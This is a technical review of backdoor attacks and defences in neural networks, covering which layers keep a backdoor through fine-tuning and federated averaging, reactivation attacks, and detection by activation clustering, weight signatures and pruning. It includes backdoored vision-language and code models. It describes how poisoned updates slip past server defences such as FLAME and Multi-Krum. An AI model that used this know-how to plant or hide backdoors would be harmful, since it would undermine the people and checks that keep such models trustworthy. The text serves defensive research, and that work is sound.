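Min, Pham and Sun (2024) focus on the classifier head in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. They first train the network to do badly on clean images and find the output neurons whose weights change most. They then restore the original weights, give those neurons new random weights, and retrain them to point away from the old ones. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, each such neuron is one row of W, so the method can change the target class's row and leave the other nine mostly unchanged.

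Backdoors can also span several layers in networks without convolutions. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) studied malware detectors made of fully connected layers. In a four-layer detector, the trigger's effect on the neurons grew with each layer. Their defence identifies suspicious neurons throughout the network and reverses the direction of their updates during fine-tuning. They report that it cut the ASR from 100% to almost zero using 1% of the training data.

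Ordinary fine-tuning remains a weak defence against backdoors in some much larger systems. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean data, the attack's success rate had fallen only from 86.4% to 73.4%. Part of that drop probably came from the robot getting generally worse at its tasks. The paper attributes the backdoor's survival partly to its spread across weights that the robot also needs for normal behaviour.

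### A backdoor confined to the classifier layers

Most of these experiments began with poisoned data, which can affect every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* comes closer to testing one half of the network alone, because its attack changes only the fully connected layers. The defender then fine-tuned those layers for 20 epochs on a few hundred clean images.

| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
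|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Above 99% throughout | 93.5% → 40.3% | Above 99% throughout |
| SVHN | 75.5% → 71.1% | Fell to 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| GTSRB | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

Placing a backdoor in the classifier layers does not by itself determine whether it survives fine-tuning. Backdoors in those layers survived almost completely in some cases and nearly disappeared in others. Even the small convolutional network gave opposite results on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

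Clean accuracy did not show whether fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. The attack lowered the small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.2% to 74.1%, and one epoch of fine-tuning raised it to 79.1%, but the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

The closest comparable experiment on convolutional layers is the attack by Ji and colleagues, which changed only those layers and lost about half its attack success rate when the user trained them on flower photographs. The two experiments differ in their triggers, starting success rates and training data, so the difference in how much they lost is weak evidence about whether a backdoor's position affects how well it survives fine-tuning.

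### Backdoors that return

A network can still respond to the trigger even if its ASR is low after fine-tuning. If a defence lowers w in the toy network from 2.5 to 1 and leaves the extractor alone, the square adds only 2 points to the speed-limit score, too few to overcome the stop sign's lead of 3. A stronger trigger that raised the third feature to 3.5 would add 3.5 points and work again without any change to the weights.

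Further poisoned training would also restore the backdoor quickly, because triggered images activate the third feature and give w a large gradient. About 40 steps on triggered images at a learning rate of 0.01 would bring w back above 1.5, compared with the about 17,000 clean steps it took to remove the backdoor in the earlier example.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that a backdoor can return after a defense. Attackers who could see the defended model's weights regained an attack success rate close to that of the undefended model. Attackers who could only send inputs and observe the outputs were also effective. They could not have changed the weights, so the defended model must still have been sensitive to some altered version of the input.

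*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) describes a similar query-only attack and proposes that researchers measure both a cleaned model's ASR and its resistance to reactivation. By that standard, many of the low ASRs reported for removal methods are incomplete evidence of removal.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested what happens when LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, is poisoned again after a defence. After two pruning-based defences, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate (ASR). The ASR rose much more slowly after a defence that removes whole directions from the weights. The comparison did not include a model that had never been backdoored, so it is unclear how much of the fast return depended on remnants of the first backdoor.

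A backdoor can return during clean training. On GTSRB, Min, Qin and colleagues found that the ASR gradually rose again as they kept tuning networks with new heads, but not when they used Feature Shift Tuning. They think the networks were gradually recovering their old backdoor features. Jin and colleagues deliberately built encoders that do this.

### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies compares backdoors in the extractor and the classifier layers under equal conditions. To do so, researchers could make two copies of one clean network and use the same trigger for both. They would train only the classifier layers of one copy and only the extractor of the other on poisoned data, keeping the remaining layers frozen at their clean weights. They would stop training both copies at the same ASR, such as 95%, and at similar clean accuracy.

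Both copies would then go through full fine-tuning with the same images, learning rate and number of steps. Training only the head would not be a fair test, because it cannot change the extractor and so can only damage a backdoor there indirectly. A clean network would need the same fine-tuning to show how often the trigger works without any backdoor.

Choosing the trigger is the main difficulty. It has to change the clean extractor's output enough for the classifier-only copy to reach the chosen ASR, which rules out the small squares that failed on frozen extractors. It must also rarely fool the clean network, or there would be little backdoor effect left to measure. Because the results for classifier-only backdoors varied so much, the researchers would have to repeat the comparison on several architectures and datasets. They could then train all the fine-tuned networks on the same few poisoned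 images and see whether one copy regained the backdoor faster than the other, or faster than the network that never had one learned it.

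## Which layers keep a backdoor through federated averaging

Fine-tuning usually starts after the attacker has lost control of a network, but in federated learning the attacker may still be contributing updates while other clients train the same weights. For the backdoor to survive, the server must accept the malicious update rather than reject it as unusual, and the backdoor must still work after the server averages that update with those of honest clients. Once the attacker stops contributing, further training by the honest clients may gradually remove the backdoor.

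A layer can work well at one stage and poorly at another. The head, for example, may link a trigger to the target class very efficiently, but a server can also easily compare clients' heads. Many experiments report only one attack success rate (ASR), which combines the effects of rejection, dilution and later correction.

### One attacker among ten

Suppose ten clients take part in each round and one of them is malicious. If the malicious client changes a weight that the other nine leave alone, the server adds only a tenth of that change to the model. If the attacker takes part in every round and aims for the same value each time, each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the weight and that value. The weight moves 65% of the way after ten rounds and 88% after twenty.

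Honest clients may also push the weight back. Let s be the share of the intended change that is in the shared model, and suppose honest training removes a fraction c of it per round. In rounds with one malicious client,

new s = 0.9(1 − c)s + 0.1.

If the attacker takes part in every round, s settles at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9c). If the attacker then leaves, s falls to (1 − c)ⁿ of that value after n rounds. The table uses two invented values for the correction rate c.

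| Invented example | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| s, attacker in every round | 69% | 36% |
| s just after an attack, attacker in one round out of five | 33% | 14% |
| s just after an attack, attacker in one round out of ten | 22% | 11% |
| Part of s that remains 20 rounds after the attacker leaves | 36% | 1% |

Federated averaging may correct some layers faster than others. Suppose a backdoor's effect is the product of a feature that fades by 5% per round and a head weight that fades by 20% per round. After 20 rounds, the trigger has 0.4% of its original effect, mostly because the head weight has almost disappeared.

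The backdoor stops working well before that. In the toy network, the square adds 5 points to the speed-limit score and has to overcome a lead of 3, so it fails once its effect drops below 60% of its original size. That takes ten rounds if only the head weight fades by 5% per round, but five if the feature fades at the same rate too. The lead varies across real images, so the ASR would decline gradually.

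A backdoor that depends on many layers at once can survive averaging, although this reasoning seems to rule it out. Zhuang and colleagues tested subnet replacement, which plants a narrow path through every layer, with one malicious client among the ten in each round. Under plain averaging, it reached an average attack success rate (ASR) of 97.9% in ResNet-18. Clean images hardly activate the path, so honest clients' training probably did little to correct it, and repeated attacks could build it up. A server that filtered updates could easily recognise the ones containing the path, which reduced the ASR to 4.4%.

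### When the server accepts the update

The main experiments by Zhuang and colleagues had 100 clients, ten of them malicious. In each of 200 rounds, ten clients trained the model, including one attacker. Because the attacks never stopped, the results show whether the server accepts malicious updates and how much averaging dilutes the backdoor, but not how long the backdoor lasts once attackers leave.

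Plain averaging accepts every update, so it is the best setting for studying dilution alone. The table gives the average ASR when the attacker poisoned the whole network and when they poisoned only the backdoor-critical layers.

| Network | Clients' data | Whole network | Critical layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | IID | 73.1% | 93.8% |
| VGG-19 | Non-IID | 74.7% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-18 | IID | 70.2% | 95.4% |
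| ResNet-18 | Non-IID | 70.5% | 89.1% |
| Small convolutional network | IID | 100.0% | 80.8% |
| Small convolutional network | Non-IID | 99.9% | 78.8% |

Changing fewer layers worked better in the two large networks and worse in the small one. The two attacks differed in how the malicious client trained and how large a change it submitted, so the choice of layers may not explain all of the difference in results. Non-IID data lowered the attack success rate of the critical-layer attack by two to ten percentage points but had almost no effect on the other attack.

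The earlier comparison between critical layers and other layers chosen at random is fairer, because only the layers differed. The server used FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates, discards outliers and adds noise. Poisoning the critical layers gave a much higher ASR than poisoning the others (84% against 3% in VGG-19, 90% against 46% in ResNet-18). Rejection cannot explain this difference, because FLAME accepted all the updates with poisoned critical layers and 98.5% of those with other poisoned layers.

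The choice of layers mattered less in ResNet-18, possibly because the attackers picked new random layers each round and so poisoned many layers over the run.

Ordinary poisoning of the whole network failed for a different reason. FLAME rejected most of the malicious updates, which kept the ASR at about 3% in both networks. Zhuang and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 16.58% for VGG-19 in this comparison but 0% for the same setting elsewhere in the paper. The higher figure matches their result for non-IID data, so they may have copied it from the wrong column. At either rate, few if any malicious updates reached the average, so this result provides little evidence about which layers resist dilution.

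The number of attackers also mattered. In ResNet-18 with non-IID data, poisoning the critical layers still worked with two malicious clients in 100 (one attack every five rounds) but failed with one (one attack every ten rounds). Zhuang and colleagues suggest that averaging neutralised the backdoor. The toy calculation shows how this could happen. At the lower correction rate, s drops from 33% to 22%, so a backdoor that needs a share of 25% would fail.

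### A head that stands out

Multi-Krum, a common defence, keeps the updates that are closest to the others. Zhuang and colleagues built a version that applies this rule to each layer separately, so the server can reject a client's head and still accept its convolutional layers.

| Network | Clients' data | ASR, filtering whole updates | ASR, filtering each layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | IID | 94.4% | 94.8% |
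| VGG-19 | Non-IID | 75.9% | 64.3% |
| ResNet-18 | IID | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Non-IID | 90.1% | 52.4% |

Layer-wise filtering helped with non-IID data but did not stop the attack. In ResNet-18, the malicious classifier head was far from the honest heads and easy to detect. The poisoned convolutional layers differed only slightly from honest ones, and Zhuang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor got past the filter in these layers.

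If the server rejected the malicious head in most rounds, the aggregated head came almost entirely from honest clients. The convolutional layers would then have had to give triggered images features that such a head already assigns to the target class, as in the last row of the toy network. Zhuang and colleagues do not report how often the server rejected each layer, so this is an inference.

### A follow-up with older baselines

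In a February 2026 follow-up, Foroughi and colleagues trained the inserted critical layers a little longer before the malicious client submitted them. For ResNet-18 defended by FLAME, they report an ASR of 96.98%, compared with 82.14% for the original critical-layer attack. FLAME accepted 89.5% of the new attack's updates and 57% of the original's.

The extra training seems to have made the backdoor itself stronger, at least in ResNet-18, so better acceptance is probably not the whole explanation. Under plain averaging, which rejects nothing, the new attack still had the higher ASR, at 96.67% compared with 84.84%. In VGG-19 behind FLAME, acceptance rose from 65.5% to 97%, but the ASR hardly changed, from 92.52% to 93%.

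The comparison with older attacks is less reliable. Foroughi and colleagues include results for ordinary data poisoning and for DBA, an attack in which each malicious client plants part of the trigger. They almost certainly took the figures for four server rules (plain averaging, Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLAME) from Zhuang and colleagues, although they do not say so. These figures match the earlier paper's non-IID results to the second decimal place, with one exception. A clean accuracy of 87.58% in the earlier paper appears as 97.58%, which looks like a copying error.

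Foroughi and colleagues also present these figures as results from the best run, whereas Zhuang and colleagues gave them as averages. If the new attack's figures do come from its best run, the comparison exaggerates its advantage. The results for the original critical-layer attack differ between the papers, so Foroughi and colleagues apparently ran that attack again. FLAME accepted 57% of the attack's ResNet-18 updates in their results, compared with 93% in the original results. Foroughi and colleagues describe their backdoors as persistent, but they did not test them after the attackers leave.

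### Replacing only the suspect layers

The server can also use differences between layers for defence. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that looks for suspicious layers in every round by finding those on which the clients disagree. It cannot use layer substitution because it has no triggered images.

For layer l, the server calculates

d(l) = average of [1 − cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)] over all pairs of clients i and j,

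where Δᵢ and Δⱼ are the two clients' changes to that layer. The value is 0 if all changes point in the same direction and rises towards 2 for a pair that points in opposite directions. The server selects the five layers with the highest values and uses them to separate likely attackers from the rest. Scores from earlier rounds help it restore honest clients that it flagged by mistake.

The server then replaces each flagged client's suspect layers with those of the most similar trusted client. It keeps the flagged client's other layers but gives the combined update only 30% of the normal weight. This is meant to remove the backdoor while keeping some of what the client learned from its data.

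Abacha and colleagues tested the new defence with 20 clients, four of them malicious, and non-IID data. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate over three attacks from 81.9% under plain averaging to 1.8%, the same rate as FLAME. Clean accuracy was 87.7% with the new defence, 90.1% with plain averaging and 83.3% with FLAME. The new defence wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of honest clients, depending on the attack, compared with about 32% for FLAME.

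The defence also worked against the attack on critical layers, limiting its ASR to 1.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, however, it wrongly flagged 16.4% of honest clients, well above the 10% limit given in the paper's summary for all attack types. The ASR stayed below 2% when up to 35% of clients were malicious, but rose to 15% at 40% and 75% at 45%.

These results support examining layers separately, but they do not show which layers hold the backdoor. Abacha and colleagues do not list the layers that the server selected. Their small network has four layers, so a rule that selects five would cover all of them, unless weights and biases count as separate layers. The paper also does not test how much of the protection comes from replacing layers and how much from the lower weight. Clients can also disagree about a layer simply because their data differ.

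### Shared extractors and private heads

Some federated systems leave certain layers out of the averaging. In FedRep, a method from 2021, clients share the feature extractor but each keeps a private head suited to its own data, so a malicious client can affect the others' models only through the extractor. FedBN shares every layer except the batch-normalisation layers.

*Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023) found such partial sharing resists backdoors, and puts the resulting ASR below 30%. Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer attacks and then designed their own attack. They trained a ResNet-10 on non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and measured the ASR in the clients' own models.

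*Neurotoxin* (2022), one of the older attacks, puts the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change. The table also includes FedPAC, in which clients share the extractor and combine heads from several clients.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FedBN | FedRep | FedPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neurotoxin* | 80.5% | 59.5% | 28.4% | 82.1% |
| DBA | 92.4% | 31.3% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| Critical layers | 95.9% | 44.6% | 12.8% | 15.8% |
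| Bad-PFL | 99.9% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 99.1% |

Private heads greatly weakened the older attacks. The critical-layer attack's ASR fell from 95.9% to 12.8%, close to the 10% expected by chance with ten classes. The head had been critical for patch triggers in ResNet-18, so an attack that relies on it should fail when each client keeps its own head. Neurotoxin's recovery under FedPAC fits this explanation, but the other two attacks remained weak there. FedBN gave less protection than the 2023 result suggests, since three of these four attacks exceeded 40% ASR.

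Fan and colleagues also checked whether the older backdoors had reached the shared extractor. They froze it and trained the private heads for 15 steps on clean and triggered images. In FedRep, Neurotoxin's ASR rose from 28% to 99%, so the heads could easily learn to use the extractor's response to the trigger.

A control experiment is needed to show that the extractor's response came from the attack. According to the main text, the same training on an unattacked extractor left the ASR at about 10%. That would mean the attack had changed the extractor and the private heads had not responded to the change. The appendix, however, describes the control as training on clean images only, which would not rule out that the heads learned a new backdoor during the 15 steps.

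The new attack adds small changes to an image that resemble features of the target class. Honest clients' private heads have already learned to recognise these features from clean data, so they don't need to learn an artificial trigger. The focused trigger in federated transfer learning is similar, but here the malicious clients can also change the extractor. The new attack's ASR under FedRep was 98%, and still 94% with only one malicious client out of 100.

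As with the focused trigger, it is unclear how much of the effect comes from a planted backdoor. Fan and colleagues themselves argue that any model trained on natural data will contain the weakness they exploit. After 45 steps of clean fine-tuning, the ASR had fallen only from 97.95% to 97.01%, as one would expect if the attack relied on ordinary features of the target class. When the server used the median of the clients' updates instead of the average, the ASR fell to 77%, which may mean that the malicious updates contributed something. But clean accuracy also fell by ten points, so the ASR may have dropped because the model was weaker.

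Private heads also gave less protection in larger networks. Under FedRep, Neurotoxin's ASR was 28% in ResNet-10, 45% in ResNet-18 and 51% in a pretrained vision transformer. A system that relies on private heads for security may become easier to attack if it switches to a larger model.

### Why clients' heads may differ more

FedRep assumes that the same features can be useful to all clients, even when the clients need different heads. This is plausible. The head's gradient is one reason to expect heads to diverge more than extractors, but the experiments here do not measure whether they do.

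Fan and colleagues show a data split in which one client has 225 pictures of cats and another has none. The head gradient is (p_k − y_k)φ_j. For the client without cats, y_k is always 0 in the cat row, so every training image pushes that row away from the image's features. The other client's cat pictures push the row towards their own features. The two clients may therefore submit opposite changes to the same weights.

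Convolutional filters receive error signals from all classes, and two clients can use the same edges and textures, so their updates to these filters should conflict less than their updates to the classifier head. But the error signal reaches the filters through the head, so differences between the clients' heads can also make their filter updates differ. Researchers could test this by applying Abacha and colleagues' measure of disagreement to every layer in a system without attackers.

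If the clients average their heads, non-IID data should remove some backdoors from the head faster and leave others unaffected. Suppose "cat" is the target class and the backdoor relies on a feature that is also active in ordinary pictures. Clients without cat pictures will repeatedly lower that feature's weight in the cat row of the head's weight matrix. If the feature is inactive on clean images, the mix of classes makes no difference.

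When clients keep private heads, the attacker trains the extractor together with one head, but the triggered features have to work with heads trained on other data. Fan and colleagues provide some evidence that this difference in data weakens attacks. Under FedRep, Neurotoxin had an attack success rate of 95% when the clients' data was IID and 28% when it was non-IID. Another older attack fell from 95% to 20%.

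These figures suggest that privacy alone does little to stop the backdoor. When all clients have similar data, their separately trained heads may be similar enough for the trigger to have the effect the attacker wants. One uncertainty is that the IID results might refer to the shared model instead of the clients' own models, as a passage in the paper suggests. However, Fan and colleagues compare the two sets of figures directly.

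Non-IID data also weakened infrequent attacks. Under FedBN, reducing the number of malicious clients from ten to one lowered Neurotoxin's ASR by 24 percentage points with IID data and by nearly 50 with non-IID data. Fan and colleagues explain that with IID data, a backdoored model already fits honest clients' data, so those clients have little reason to change it. With non-IID data, honest clients adapt the model to their own data and gradually overwrite the backdoor.

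Even a client that starts from the full shared model may not keep the backdoor. Some systems let each client train a separate model with a penalty for moving too far from the shared one. In three such systems, Neurotoxin reached an average ASR of 93% in the shared model and 73% in the clients' models. Without the penalty, ASR in the clients' models was 12%. The penalty can therefore matter as much as the strength of the backdoor in the shared model.

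### After the attacker leaves

When malicious clients take part until the end of training, a high attack success rate may only mean that they repair the backdoor as fast as the other clients damage it. To measure durability, researchers have to remove the attackers and keep training.

An early test in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* used an attacker who took part in only one round and enlarged their update to offset the averaging. The backdoor immediately worked almost 100% of the time, then faded over the following rounds. Data poisoning alone failed to plant a backdoor in a single round. *Data and Model Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Wireless Federated Learning*, a 2023 survey, concludes that backdoors from poisoned data fade quickly and that those made by changing the weights directly last longer.

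A backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* suggests that green cars were more similar to honest clients' own pictures, so those clients' updates were more likely to overwrite the backdoor. In the earlier calculation, c depends on the trigger as well as the layer.

Neurotoxin is designed to make c small directly, by the same logic as silent features in fine-tuning. But it selects individual weights across the network, so its success does not show whether a backdoor lasts longer in the extractor or the head. Its weak results under FedRep show that a backdoor built to survive averaging can still fail when combined with a client's private head.

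Other researchers have improved durability without choosing layers. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) makes the attacker anticipate how other clients will change the model. After 100 attacks at random points in the first 500 rounds, its backdoor still worked 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for a baseline attack. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on many combinations of parts of a trigger. On German traffic signs, it reports an ASR more than 50% above the baseline's 120 rounds after the attack. In Fan and colleagues' tests, the same method reached 97% under plain averaging but only 17% under FedRep.

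Two studies from 2025 give almost opposite explanations of what makes a backdoor last. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that honest updates dilute a backdoor when it is too closely tied to the ordinary task. They therefore design triggers that make the network respond as differently as possible to clean and triggered images. Fan and colleagues instead make the trigger resemble ordinary features, so that honest training maintains the network's response to it.

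Both explanations can be right, since backdoors can also survive fine-tuning in either way. The most vulnerable backdoors would then fall between these cases, using weights that are active on clean images but that honest clients' training would change. Such weights can be in the extractor or the head.

*Persistent and Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Layerwise Model Poisoning* (NeurIPS 2025) makes the most direct claim about layers. It proposes poisoning specific layers so that an attacker who takes part only briefly can leave a lasting backdoor, and tests this on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and Reddit posts. Its abstract does not name the layers or give success rates, so it does not indicate whether convolutional or linear classifier layers keep a backdoor better.

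*Coupled Trigger Optimization and Vulnerable Parameter Alignment for Persistent Backdoor Attacks* (ICML 2026) focuses on directions in the weights rather than whole layers. It argues that a backdoor lasts when the trigger's effect on the features lines up with directions that stay stable under averaging. A direction can involve many layers, or only some of the weights in one layer. If this account is correct, two backdoors in the same layer could fade at very different rates, and a ranking of whole layers would miss the difference.

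## What inspection of each layer reveals

A backdoor that would survive fine-tuning or averaging is no use to an attacker if someone finds it first. Defenders can inspect the features that images produce, inspect the weights, or remove units and see what changes. The toy network suggests that these methods should expose some backdoors more easily than others. In one of its backdoored versions, the third feature responds to the yellow square and the head puts weight on that feature. In the other, the head is clean and the square shifts a stop sign's first two features.

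| | Third feature and head weight | First two features shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Features of a stop sign with the square | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 4, 0) |
| Features of a real speed-limit sign | (1, 4, 0) | (1, 4, 0) |
| Head | One raised weight | Same as in a clean network |
| Units silent on clean images | Third feature | None that the backdoor needs |

A defender could find the first backdoor in the head or in the features just before it. The second is entirely in the feature extractor and shows up in neither place. To find it, the defender would have to look at earlier layers, where the features of a stop sign with a square still differ from those of a speed-limit sign.

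### The features just before the head

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes a method for defenders who have the training data but do not trust it. They train the network, run the training images through it and record the outputs of the last hidden layer, which are the input to the head. For each label, they reduce these outputs to a few dimensions and split the images into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

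The idea is that the network gives triggered images and real images of the target class the same label for different reasons. It labels the real images based on features of the target class, but the triggered ones based on features of the original class together with the trigger. On MNIST, detection improved when the method used only the last hidden layer.

Tran, Li and Madry proposed another method, spectral signatures, in the same year. It finds the direction in which the features of one class vary most and treats the images furthest along it as suspect. Suppose that a share r of the images with the target label carry the trigger, and that their average features lie a distance D from those of the real images. The poisoned images then add

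r(1 − r)D²

to the variance in that direction. If the class has 5,000 real images and 500 poisoned ones, r(1 − r) is about 0.083. With only 50 poisoned images it is about 0.01, and the poison is much harder to tell from ordinary variation.

Both methods need D to be large at the layer they examine, but it often is not. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clean and poisoned features separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. Min, Qin and colleagues saw the same poor separation at a poisoning rate of 1%.

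Clustering can also raise false alarms, because k-means returns two groups whether or not the data is poisoned. The defender also needs to measure how well the groups separate, for example with the silhouette score. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied this score to triggers that work on networks nobody has attacked. Image sets containing triggered images scored no higher than clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. This would be expected if such triggers imitate features that the network already associates with the target class, as in the second column of the table.

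### An earlier layer can be more telling

Jebreel and colleagues tested whether the layer before the classifier is the best one to examine. For each layer l, they averaged the outputs for clean images of the target class to get a centre c. They then measured how closely the layer's output a for any other image pointed in the same direction, using the cosine similarity

cos(a, c) = a·c / (‖a‖ ‖c‖).

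One study compared clean images of the target class with triggered images that the network assigned to that class, across six attacks on two networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2. The gap between the two groups widened with depth and usually peaked in the second half of the network. It then narrowed as the trigger took effect and the triggered images moved towards the target class. With a patch trigger on MobileNetV2, trained on the GTSRB traffic signs, the two groups already looked alike at the end of the feature extractor.

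Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the largest gap the "critical layer". Triggered images look most unlike the target class there, but the layer may not contain the weights that carry the backdoor, so the term does not mean the same as "backdoor-critical layer" in layer substitution.

A defender without triggered images cannot measure this gap directly, so the method finds the layer at which clean images make their biggest jump towards the centre of their own class. In nearly every case, the gap was largest at that layer or at one of the two before it. The method sums an image's similarities at these three layers and flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average.

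The following averages cover all six attacks. SCAn is another detector that normally examines the features before the classifier layers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18: detected | False alarms | GTSRB, MobileNetV2: detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 96.9% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 12.3% |
| SCAn | 79.9% | 1.6% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| Three selected layers | 98.1% | 1.3% | 100% | 5.9% |

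A false-alarm rate of 5.9% would still be a nuisance in a car that reads thousands of signs. These averages also reflect differences between the detectors other than the choice of layer, so a further experiment gave each detector the features from the selected layers. With these features, activation clustering detected 96.3% of traffic-sign images containing the patch, up from 0.3%, and SCAn detected 86.2%, up from 46.1%. The new method detected only 1.3% when it used the features just before the classifier.

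How much inspecting an earlier layer helps depends on the attack. Jebreel and colleagues tested their detector on single layers of ResNet-18 against two attacks, one that slightly warps the whole image and one that gives each image its own trigger.

| Layer | Warped images detected | Image-specific triggers detected |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0% | 78.7% |
| 7 | 68.8% | 88.8% |
| 8 | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 9 | 59.8% | 99.1% |
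| 10 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

By the paper's definition, the last layer outputs the class scores, so layer 9 would be the end of the extractor. Moving back one layer from layer 9 made a large difference for the image-warping attack but almost none for the other attack. The class scores were nearly useless, as expected, because a successful trigger makes them resemble those of the target class.

An attacker who knows about the detector can train the network to keep triggered features close to the target class's centre at every layer. Jebreel and colleagues tried this with a patch on CIFAR-10. At one setting, clean accuracy fell only from 91.5% to 90.3%, and the ASR stayed at 97%. Activation clustering detected just 26% of triggered images and SCAn detected none, but the three-layer method still detected 94%. A slightly stronger setting cut the three-layer method's detection rate to 24% but also lowered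 clean accuracy to 80%. A trigger seems harder to disguise throughout the network than at the end of the extractor, although the experiment covers only one attack on one network.

### The target class's row of weights

Inspecting the head's weights requires no images. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) start from the fact that each training image adds a positive multiple of its features to its label's row in the head and subtracts from the other rows. In a poisoned dataset, the target class's row receives positive contributions from images of every class, because the attacker puts the trigger on all kinds of images, while each other row receives them only from its own class. If the features are never negative, as is the case after a ReLU, the target row should have a higher average weight than the rest.

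To test for this, Fields and colleagues calculate the average weight of each row and then

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest).

Suppose the averages in an eight-class network range from −0.02 to 0.03, and the second largest is 0. Q is then 0.03/0.05 = 0.6. For eight classes, a value above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

The test was run on 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. When the trigger was a coloured polygon, the test with a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of backdoored networks and falsely flagged 3.8% of clean ones. More poisoning tended to give a higher Q, so stronger attacks were easier to find.

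The results for Instagram-style filters are less clear because the text and the table disagree. At a 9% false-alarm rate, the text gives a miss rate of 2% and the table gives 16.3%. The rest of the table supports the higher figure, since even a threshold that flagged 44.6% of clean networks missed 4.7% of the backdoored ones. A weaker signature for filters would also fit the layer-substitution results for ResNet-18, where the head was critical for patch triggers but not for a filter.

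The argument assumes that the trigger works on images of every class. If it works only on stop signs, the target row gains the features of just one other class. Averaging a row's weights also misses changes that raise some and lower others, which matters when an attacker edits the head directly. If the head is clean, it has no signature to find. Poisoned data does not always leave a clear mark either. In some of Yu and colleagues' backdoored networks, the target class's weights had hardly grown.

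*On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) examined language models that predict whether code is defective. In four of them, the researchers froze all the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier on poisoned data, so any learned backdoor had to be in the classifier. The ASR was above 60%, yet the target class's weights showed no major shift. Fully fine-tuned models showed no major shift either.

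One possible reason is that features in transformers can be negative, so adding them to a row need not raise its average. Q would not have helped, because with two classes the gap between the two averages is also the full range, so Q is always 1. A backdoor confined to the classifier may therefore not be visible in the classifier's weights.

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the TrojAI programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about weight analysis in general. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. They say that trigger inversion, which works backwards from the model to find a trigger that activates the backdoor, was arguably the programme's most successful approach, though it needs far more computation.

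### Removing silent units

Gu and colleagues found units in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, targets such units. As Dunnett and colleagues describe it, the defender runs clean images through the network and ranks the filters in the last convolutional layer by average activation. The defender removes the least active filters first and stops when accuracy on separate clean images drops below a set limit. Fine-tuning then recovers some of the lost accuracy.

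Pruning and fine-tuning make up for each other's weaknesses. Fine-tuning on clean data barely changes the head weight of a feature that is silent on clean inputs, but that silence makes the feature one of the first to be pruned. In the toy network, a defender could remove the third feature without changing the sign of the output on any clean input.

This does not work when the backdoor shares units with the ordinary task. If the square shifts the first two features, removing them also destroys the network's ability to recognise signs. Similarly, Fine-Pruning weakened Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor but also ruined clean accuracy.

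Dunnett and colleagues doubt that most networks have a separate set of backdoor units to remove. They cite earlier measurements in which adding the trigger changed most filters' outputs at least a little, and the filters did not fall into two distinct groups.

Huang and Bu (2023), in *Adversarial Feature Map Pruning for Backdoor*, look for suspicious units by testing each feature map, which is the output of one convolutional filter across the image. They make a small change to clean images that alters the map's output as much as possible, then check how many images the network still classifies correctly. They suspect the maps for which accuracy falls most, so a map can be active on clean images and still be removed. They set the weights of one map in 64 to zero and fine-tune the network.

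The two methods gave very different results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning.

| Trigger | ASR after Fine-Pruning | ASR after feature-map pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 16.1% | 1.7% |
| Blended picture | 96.8% | 6.4% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 96.7% | 1.9% |
| Pattern that differs between images | 82.9% | 2.9% |
| Image warping | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Clean accuracy averaged about 92% for both methods. Fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 54%, so the choice of maps apparently contributed much to the newer method's success. On CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, the newer method's average ASR was below 0.4%, compared with 71% and 60% for Fine-Pruning. The main results do not break down the removed maps by layer, so they do not show where the backdoors were.

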